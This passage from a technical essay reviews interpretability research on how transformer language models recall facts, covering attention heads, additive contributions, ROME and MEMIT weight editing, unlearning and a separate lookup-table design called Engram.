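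Some of these mappings look like facts, such as "iPod" to "Apple". Others are closer to guesses based on a name. One head maps "Sven" to "Swedish" and "stadt" to "Germany", which would often give the right answer for a person or town that the model has no stored facts about.

The method also uses raw embeddings, while a head in layer 37 receives a vector that 36 layers have already changed. A mapping in the matrix might have no effect on that vector, and the head might respond to information that the embeddings don't contain. The percentages therefore approximate how often heads hold the relevant association, and could be too high or too low.

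Applying the matrix to the real subject representation would solve this problem but create another. If the MLPs have already written "Apple" into the vector, a head that only copies company names would produce "Apple" even though its parameters don't associate the iPod with Apple.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also reads heads' functions from their weights, and does so in more models, including Llama-3.1. The heads it finds that implement relations are mostly in the middle and upper layers. In Llama-3.1, heads that share parameters often implement the same or similar relations.

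Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) showed in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* that a single head can strongly affect the answer. They gave Pythia-1.4b a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital. Multiplying the output of one head in layer 15 by −0.7 made the model repeat the false capital in 88% of cases and give the true one in 4%, across almost 63,000 combinations of countries and cities. A negative factor makes the head work against the true answer, so this doesn't show that the head was the only source of that answer. Making the model favour the true capital was harder.

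### Several partial answers can add up

The relation might not have to act as a query. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) argue in *Summing Up The Facts* that models mainly add up separate contributions, some based on the subject and some on the relation, none of which needs to identify the answer alone.

They studied Pythia-2.8b, using 106 handwritten prompts about ten relations. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions, they could separate what it obtained from the name from what it obtained from the relation. They then converted each part into its contribution to the scores of the output tokens. In the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they found four kinds of contribution at the final position:

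- **Subject heads** get their information mainly from the name. One promotes "basketball" and "NBA". Heads that specialise in countries can promote "USA" for the same name, although the prompt is about sport.
- **Relation heads** get theirs mainly from "plays the sport of". The most important one promotes "games", "soccer", "tennis" and "football", all of which rank above "basketball".
- **Mixed heads** draw on both.
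- **MLPs** promote many sports, with little regard to the athlete.

Only "basketball" is both a sport and associated with Jordan, so it gains from both types of information. The table shows this for one mixed head in layer 22. The totals also include the rest of the prompt, so they differ slightly from the sum of the two columns.

| Token | Score from the name | Score from the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
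| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

The relation alone favours "games", and the name alone favours "basketball" by a small margin. Adding the two puts "basketball" first. Across the dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that suppressed the answer. Removing the direct contribution of any one group increased the model's prediction error on every relation tested, by 11% to 714%.

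If a subject head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about Jordan's nationality, the relation doesn't determine what that head extracts. Chughtai and colleagues did find heads whose attention to the subject's name varied with the relation in an understandable way, as it would if the relation served as a query. But they found only a handful, all concerned with countries.

This account may work best for the type of fact they tested. They chose relations with clear answer categories, such as sports and countries, where the category rules out most of the subject's other attributes. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris, so a general boost to cities can't determine which one answers a question about her birthplace. For such facts, the relation probably has to influence which information attention takes from the name.

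The additive account resembles what Rohweder and colleagues found with linear maps, in which one part of the formula brings out associations with a country and the other favours the type of answer. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that this can work without MLPs by constructing a one-layer model in which separate heads process the subject and the relation, and their combined output gives the right attribute.

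Larger models may not keep the two types of information so separate. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that promoted the right sport for each athlete while attending only to the relation's words. When they stopped those words from attending to the athlete's name, the head no longer favoured the right sport. Information about the athlete had therefore reached the head through the relation's words, and attention knockout at the final position can miss this kind of indirect route.

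### Attributes of the relation

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work focused too much on the subject. They repeated causal tracing but added noise to the relation's words instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP and attention outputs at the last relation token had an average effect of 2.23 percentage points, while no other position exceeded 0.06. Results in GPT-J were similar. The effects in Llama-2 were much smaller, at 0.06 points for the last relation token and no more than 0.02 elsewhere.

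In these prompts, the last relation token is also the final token, where the model produces its answer. Restoring information there is bound to help, so the peak is only weak evidence that this token has a special role in processing relations.

For each relation, the researchers also collected 200 possible answers, such as countries for "is a citizen of", and measured what share of the top 50 tokens projected from this position were on the list. The share rose until about layer 36 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, then levelled off. Blocking MLPs at the final token reduced the share much more than blocking attention did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model builds up knowledge about the relation, mainly through MLPs, and extracts the answer from that knowledge.

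This can be consistent with the finding that attention usually extracts the answer, because the two studies measured different things. An extraction event requires the exact answer, while Liu and colleagues counted any answer that would suit the relation. MLPs could promote "France", "Spain" and "Germany" together, and attention could supply the information about the subject that favours "Germany". Chughtai and colleagues found a similar division in Pythia, where the MLPs at the final position promoted the whole category without favouring the right member.

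Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the answer's rank and the share of relation words across the layers of GPT-2 XL. This is weak evidence that the answer comes from the relation words, because any two quantities that rise steadily through the layers will correlate strongly.

### Evidence from newer models

Choe and colleagues intervened at the subject's last token in their comparison of 17 models, so it doesn't test extraction at the final position. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, examined that position in three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They stopped each model just before it wrote the second entity in a sentence, then trained a linear probe to identify the relation from the outputs of individual attention heads. The probe had five examples of each of five relations,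 so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Accuracy in all four models was about 90% with the heads' complete outputs and about 65% with only the part that came from the subject's last token. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from elsewhere in the prompt, as it does in the older models.

The 65% is harder to interpret. Heads may take different information from the name depending on the relation, as the query account predicts. But the relation can also be inferred from the type of subject, since a sentence about a film is more likely to mention a director than a capital city. Popovič and Färber caution that their analysis explains the probe's decisions, not the model's computation. A stricter test would change the relation while keeping the subject fixed and measure whether the heads take different information from the name.

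*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that the attention circuits for recalling facts about individuals developed during a plateau in training, when the model's recall wasn't yet improving. The attention patterns that the model acquired early in training were worse for recall than those it had before learning began, probably because it was first learning which answers are common for each type of attribute. This would fit the model learning to use the relation to narrow down the type of answer before it learns to retrieve the particular fact from the name.

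## What editing and removing facts shows about where they are stored

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's activations while it processed a prompt. Editing changes the weights, which is where any stored fact must be. A model may place the Space Needle in Paris after researchers rewrite the weights of one MLP, but this does not prove that the MLP held the original fact about Seattle.

A successful edit to a layer doesn't establish that the layer stored the original fact, because the new association could outweigh an old one that remains in another layer. For that inference to hold, edits should work only where the model stores the fact, and they should remove the old fact.

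### How ROME rewrites an association

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the editing method of Meng and colleagues, changes only W₂, the second matrix of one MLP. It treats W₂ as an associative memory, in which multiplying the matrix by a key should return the matching value. The key is the whole list of neuron activations (6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL) and the value is the MLP's whole output (1,600 numbers), so one association can involve every neuron in the layer, whereas in the per-neuron view each neuron has its own key and value.

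Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The researchers run the model on short texts that end with "Space Needle" and average the neuron activations at the last subject token. They use 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, so that the key doesn't depend on one context.
2. **Find the value.** They search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", which helps to preserve what kind of thing the subject is.
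3. **Change the matrix.** They calculate an update that makes the key produce the new value while disturbing other associations as little as possible.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here W is the old matrix, k is the key and v is the new value. The matrix C summarises which keys the layer usually receives, based on a sample of Wikipedia text. The term v − Wk is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The update is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

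As a small example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, with key (1, 0) and new value (0, 1). The layer currently returns the key unchanged, so Λ = ((0, 1) − (1, 0)) / 1 = (−1, 1). The update has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
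| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a partly similar subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The third key overlaps with the edited one by 0.6, so its output shifts by 0.6 times (−1, 1). C can reduce such side effects for common keys. If nearly all the keys in the sample were (0.6, 0.8), the update would leave that key's output almost unchanged but would change the output for (0, 1) to about (0.75, 0.25).

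Side effects like these also occur in trained models. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* describes a small transformer trained on 2,048 invented entities arranged in circles, with relations such as "two places clockwise". The model's internal vectors reproduced the circles. Editing one entity's neighbour distorted the vectors of other entities too, and the distortion grew with the distance between the old neighbour and the new one. Llama and Mamba models showed similar distortions for concepts such as the days of the week. The weights that an edit changes therefore affect more than one fact.

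ROME does not search for the old association with Seattle. Its second step finds a new value vector that makes the rest of the network answer "Paris", so the method could succeed in any layer whose output the later layers can use, even if that layer did not store the original fact.

### Do edits work best where tracing peaks?

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, replacing a true answer with a false one in each edit. The table compares ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, which adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the new answer becomes likely.

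| Model | Original prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Edited with ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The third shows how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low score reduces it sharply.

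Fine-tuning changed every requested fact, but it also made the model answer wrongly for most similar subjects. ROME mostly avoided this, so it did more than make one answer more likely everywhere. However, its edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change how the model completes a sentence that starts with Seattle and should end with its landmark. ROME therefore edits what the model retrieves after reading a name, rather than a single central record of the fact.

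Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at layer 18 of 48 and at the last subject token, close to the causal tracing peak at layer 15. Editing late attention sublayers instead made the model repeat the new answer without applying the change more widely. They took the match between the editing and tracing results as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts.

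The match is between two averages, though. If the model stored one fact at layer 8 and another at layer 28, the average location would be layer 18, but neither fact would be there. A stronger test would check whether the best layer for editing a particular fact is also the layer where tracing locates it.

### The layers that MEMIT edits

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to thousands of facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers. They used the severing test to choose the layers where freezing the MLPs at the last subject token made the largest difference.

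| Model | Edited layers (counting from 0) | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (28 layers) | 3–8 | 14–32% |
| GPT-NeoX (44 layers) | 6–10 | 16–25% |

For each fact, MEMIT first finds a vector that would produce the new answer if it appeared at the last layer to be edited. It then edits the layers in order, starting with the lowest. In GPT-J, layer 3 supplies one sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies one fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recalculates the activations after each step because every edit alters the input to later layers.

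After 10,000 edits, MEMIT scored 85.8 in GPT-J and 82.0 in GPT-NeoX. ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, scored 50.3 in GPT-J, little better than chance on each of the three measures. These results show that the chosen layers can hold many new associations, but they don't show that those layers held the old ones.

MEMIT's success also doesn't favor either the early-layer or the middle-layer view, because the ranges of layers it edits are compatible with both. GPT-J's range starts at 14% of the model's depth, within the region where Pythia looks up an athlete's sport, and ends close to the relative depth of the tracing peak in GPT-2 XL.

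In a comparison of five sets of layers, editing more layers worked better, and editing late MLPs worked considerably worse. Editing attention was also much less effective. These results are evidence that the choice of weights matters, but timing could explain the poor results for late MLPs. Once attention has copied information about the subject to the end of the prompt, a change at the subject's name comes too late to affect the answer. Late edits would then fail even for facts that the model stored in late layers.

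### Tracing doesn't predict edit success

Peter Hase and colleagues made the fact-by-fact comparison in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They selected 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one, restoring five MLP layers at a time. They then edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, the method's default for this model, and at eight other layers from 1 to 28. (These numbers start at 1, so MEMIT's range becomes layers 4 to 9.)

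They measured success with a rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

An edit that raises the new answer from 2% to 98%, for example, has a score of 0.96/0.98, or about 98%.

If editing works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best at layers where tracing has a strong effect. But at layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits were very slightly less successful when the tracing effect was stronger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

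High success rates may partly explain why tracing did not predict edit success. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the variance explained by the choice of layer may reflect failures at layer 28. But the researchers found the same result when they measured success with rephrased prompts or similar subjects, and when they repeated the analysis in GPT-2 XL.

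The high success rates are a problem for inferring storage from editing, because by that reasoning GPT-J would have to store each fact in almost every layer. MEMIT's poor results in late layers don't contradict those rates. MEMIT was tested on inserting many facts at once and making them generalise, while the rewrite score covers one fact and the exact prompt used to edit it.

Hase and colleagues also tried to make editing more like tracing. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, replacing it with the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject, and making the model give the true answer despite the noise. They used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Across all combinations of task and method, tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. The relationship was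 strongest when the model had to give the true answer despite the noise, the task most like tracing.

The erasure results are the most relevant to storage, because knowing where a fact is stored should help in deleting it, even if a new fact can be written anywhere. However, tracing was almost no help with erasure either.

Hase and colleagues report that edit success is unrelated to where the model stores facts "as measured by Causal Tracing". The qualification matters because a fact could be in layer 3's weights, have its largest tracing effect at layer 8 and be easiest to edit at layer 6. The weak relationship between tracing effects and edit success therefore doesn't show which layer's weights contain the original fact.

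### Overriding a fact without removing it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added. Suppose several MLPs together add 1.0 unit of "Seattle" to the vector at "Needle", and an edited MLP adds 3.0 units of "Paris". The model answers "Paris", although the weights that produce "Seattle" are unchanged. If a different context reduced the edited MLP's contribution to 0.8 units, the model would answer "Seattle" again.

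In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where an edited model returns to its old answer, which they call superficial editing. In one example, they used ROME to change LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model gave the new answer to a plain prompt, but went back to "Joe Biden" when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before the prompt.

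The tests put three kinds of text before the prompt: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing both the subject and the old answer. The table shows how often the old answer returned in the same model on examples from CounterFact. AlphaEdit is a more recent editing method.

| Method | Edit works on the plain prompt | Old answer returns after summary | Old answer returns after repetition | Old answer returns after question |
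|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 73% | 68% | 35% |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where superficial editing had occurred, so these failure rates aren't typical. But they show that an edit can succeed on all the usual prompts and still often be reversed on others.

It is less clear that the old answer comes from the weights. All three kinds of text mention the old answer, so the model could be copying it from the prompt. A control would be to ask the edited model about a false answer it never associated with the subject, such as "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?" If it answered "Angela Merkel" as often as it had answered "Joe Biden", copying would be enough to explain the reversals.

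Xie and colleagues also found that the additional text made the new answer harder to read from the last subject token in the early layers, roughly layers 5 to 15, though it still ranked above the old answer there. Attention heads in the later layers brought the old answer to the final position. Zeroing the most active of these heads in the ROME-edited LLaMA model reduced the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

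This would make sense if attention heads store associations of their own, as Geva and colleagues proposed, because an edit to one MLP would leave those associations intact. But heads that copy names from earlier in the prompt would produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What an edit changes in Gemma

Friedman and Song examined what happens to the old answer after an edit, without mentioning that answer in the prompt. They edited a fact in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT and compared the model's internal features before and after. They found these features with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates the MLPs with a large number of units, many of which respond to a recognisable concept.

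In their main example, they changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. New features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, within the range that MEMIT had edited, and a feature that promotes "Italy" appeared at the same token in layer 17. Most of the features that disappeared were at the final position in layers 15 to 25 and at the words "in the" before the city. Several of them responded to phrases about Paris, such as one about the Louvre. Edits to facts about the Taj Mahal and the Pentium II processor followed the same pattern.

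The edit looks more like an override than a replacement, with new information at the name preventing the model from selecting the old answer later. If the edit had replaced Paris with Rome, we might expect features for Paris to disappear at the end of the name as well. This evidence is only suggestive, because the transcoder may have missed features that changed at the name. It was trained on the unedited model and reproduced the edited one less well. One measure of its quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts.

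Friedman and Song also compared eight bands of layers, using MEMIT to edit the same 1,000 CounterFact records in each. The band they chose, layers 3 to 10, includes both the early layers where lookup may begin and the middle layers where tracing effects usually peak. Comparing narrower bands, and checking whether the old answer can return, would test the two views better.

### What each view predicts for removing a fact

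Removing a fact, which researchers call unlearning, is a better test of storage than replacing it because no new answer can hide the old one. Removal should have different effects in the two designs compared earlier. In Design A, the early MLP only identifies the Space Needle. In Design B, it also writes 0.6 of the 1.0 units of "Seattle", and the middle MLP can't add the remaining 0.4 without that 0.6.

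| Association removed | "Seattle" left in Design A | "Seattle" left in Design B |
|---|---|---|
| From the middle MLP only | 0 | 0.6 |
| From the early MLP only | 1.0 | 0 |

In Design A, the early MLP contains no association with Seattle to remove. Researchers could still stop the model from answering "Seattle" by deleting the signal that identifies the Space Needle, but the model would also lose other facts about it, such as its height. Suppressing an entity cell could have this broader effect. Removing a fact from early layers therefore supports Design B only if other facts about the same subject survive.

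In Design B, removing the association from the middle MLP leaves more than half of the attribute in the vector. The model might stop answering the original prompt correctly, but rephrasing the question or training the model further could recover the answer. If attention heads also associate "Space Needle" with "Seattle" in their own parameters, the fact could remain in the model even after removal from both MLPs.

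These predictions assume that the method deletes the association. Training a model not to say "Seattle" could instead add a signal that suppresses it. Suppose the original MLPs still write 1.0 unit and a changed layer writes −1.0. The total is zero, as it would be after deletion. But if later training halves the suppressing signal, the total rises to 0.5. To distinguish suppression from deletion, researchers need to check whether the fact comes back after further training on data that doesn't include it, as well as whether the model can answer rephrased questions about it.

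*Mechanistic Unlearning* starts from the idea that unlearning should target the components that look facts up. It selects MLPs by their effect on the components that move or decode the answer. This should be a better guide than tracing for removing an attribute at its source, since an MLP can have a large tracing effect without writing the attribute. Design B is the only one of the two designs in which a measure of direct effects would select the early MLP. Comparing how long the removal lasts after changes to each set of layers would therefore test the two designs as well as the method.

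Xie and colleagues examined unlearned versions of LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct that could still produce the supposedly forgotten answer. Particular attention heads again contributed to it. They split these heads' output matrices into separate directions and removed the 5% that contributed most to the old answer, which reduced its probability from 54% to 35%. Removing 10% reduced it to 29%.

The information was evidently still available to these heads, whether from their own weights, from earlier MLPs or from the prompt. The result doesn't show which of these sources still held it. It also doesn't show how often unlearning fails, because the researchers were studying cases where it had failed.

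### Moving the lookup into a separate table

Researchers can also investigate storage by building a model with a designated place for lookup. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) presents Engram, a design by the AI company DeepSeek that adds a large table of vectors to a mixture-of-experts model. The table is meant to keep the rest of the network from using computation to recognise familiar sequences of tokens.

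*Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), a paper on the hardware needed for such tables, explains how the lookup works. At each token, the model takes short sequences of neighbouring tokens, such as the last two and the last three. Hash functions convert each sequence into positions in the table. The model retrieves the vectors at those positions, converts them to the right length and uses them in its computation. At the end of "Beats Music", hashing the last two tokens would give the positions of the corresponding entries.

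The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 16 billion possible pairs. The table in the largest version, Engram-40B, has 18.5 billion parameters, about one for each pair. It therefore can't hold a separate vector for every pair, and different sequences have to share entries.

The table connects to the network immediately before the attention sublayer in only a few layers, for example layers 2 and 15 of 36, about 6% and 42% of the way through the model. Layer 2 is at the depth where ordinary models begin merging tokens, and layer 15 is close to where tracing peaks in some of them. This placement doesn't favour either view, since the designers supply looked-up information at both depths.

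Removal experiments are much simpler with Engram, because researchers can switch off its table and leave the rest of the network unchanged. They can then compare the model's performance on factual questions and on reading tasks, where the prompt contains the answer. If the table supplies facts that the rest of the model lacks, switching it off should damage factual answers much more than reading. If it mainly helps the model recognise words and names, reading should suffer as well.

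Even if switching off the table caused a large drop only on factual questions, this still wouldn't show whether the table stores the facts themselves. The entry for "Beats Music" might contain "Apple", or it might contain an identity code that later MLPs use to retrieve "Apple", and the drop would be the same in both cases. Switching off the table would also put the network in a state it never encountered in training, as zeroing MLP outputs does.

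Probing the entries could separate these possibilities. Unlike a subject representation in an ordinary model, an entry is the same in every context and exists before any layer acts on it. Researchers could train a probe to predict owners from the entries for some companies, then test it on others. If the probe succeeded on names that gave no clue to the owner, the table would contain at least some of the attributes themselves.

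That finding would still be about a model trained with a lookup table. An ordinary transformer has to use the same MLPs and attention heads to recognise names and retrieve facts, and training may divide these tasks between them differently. Engram shows that engineers can give a model a separate lookup for short sequences of tokens, but it doesn't show that the early MLPs of GPT-2 XL or Llama already work as such a lookup.
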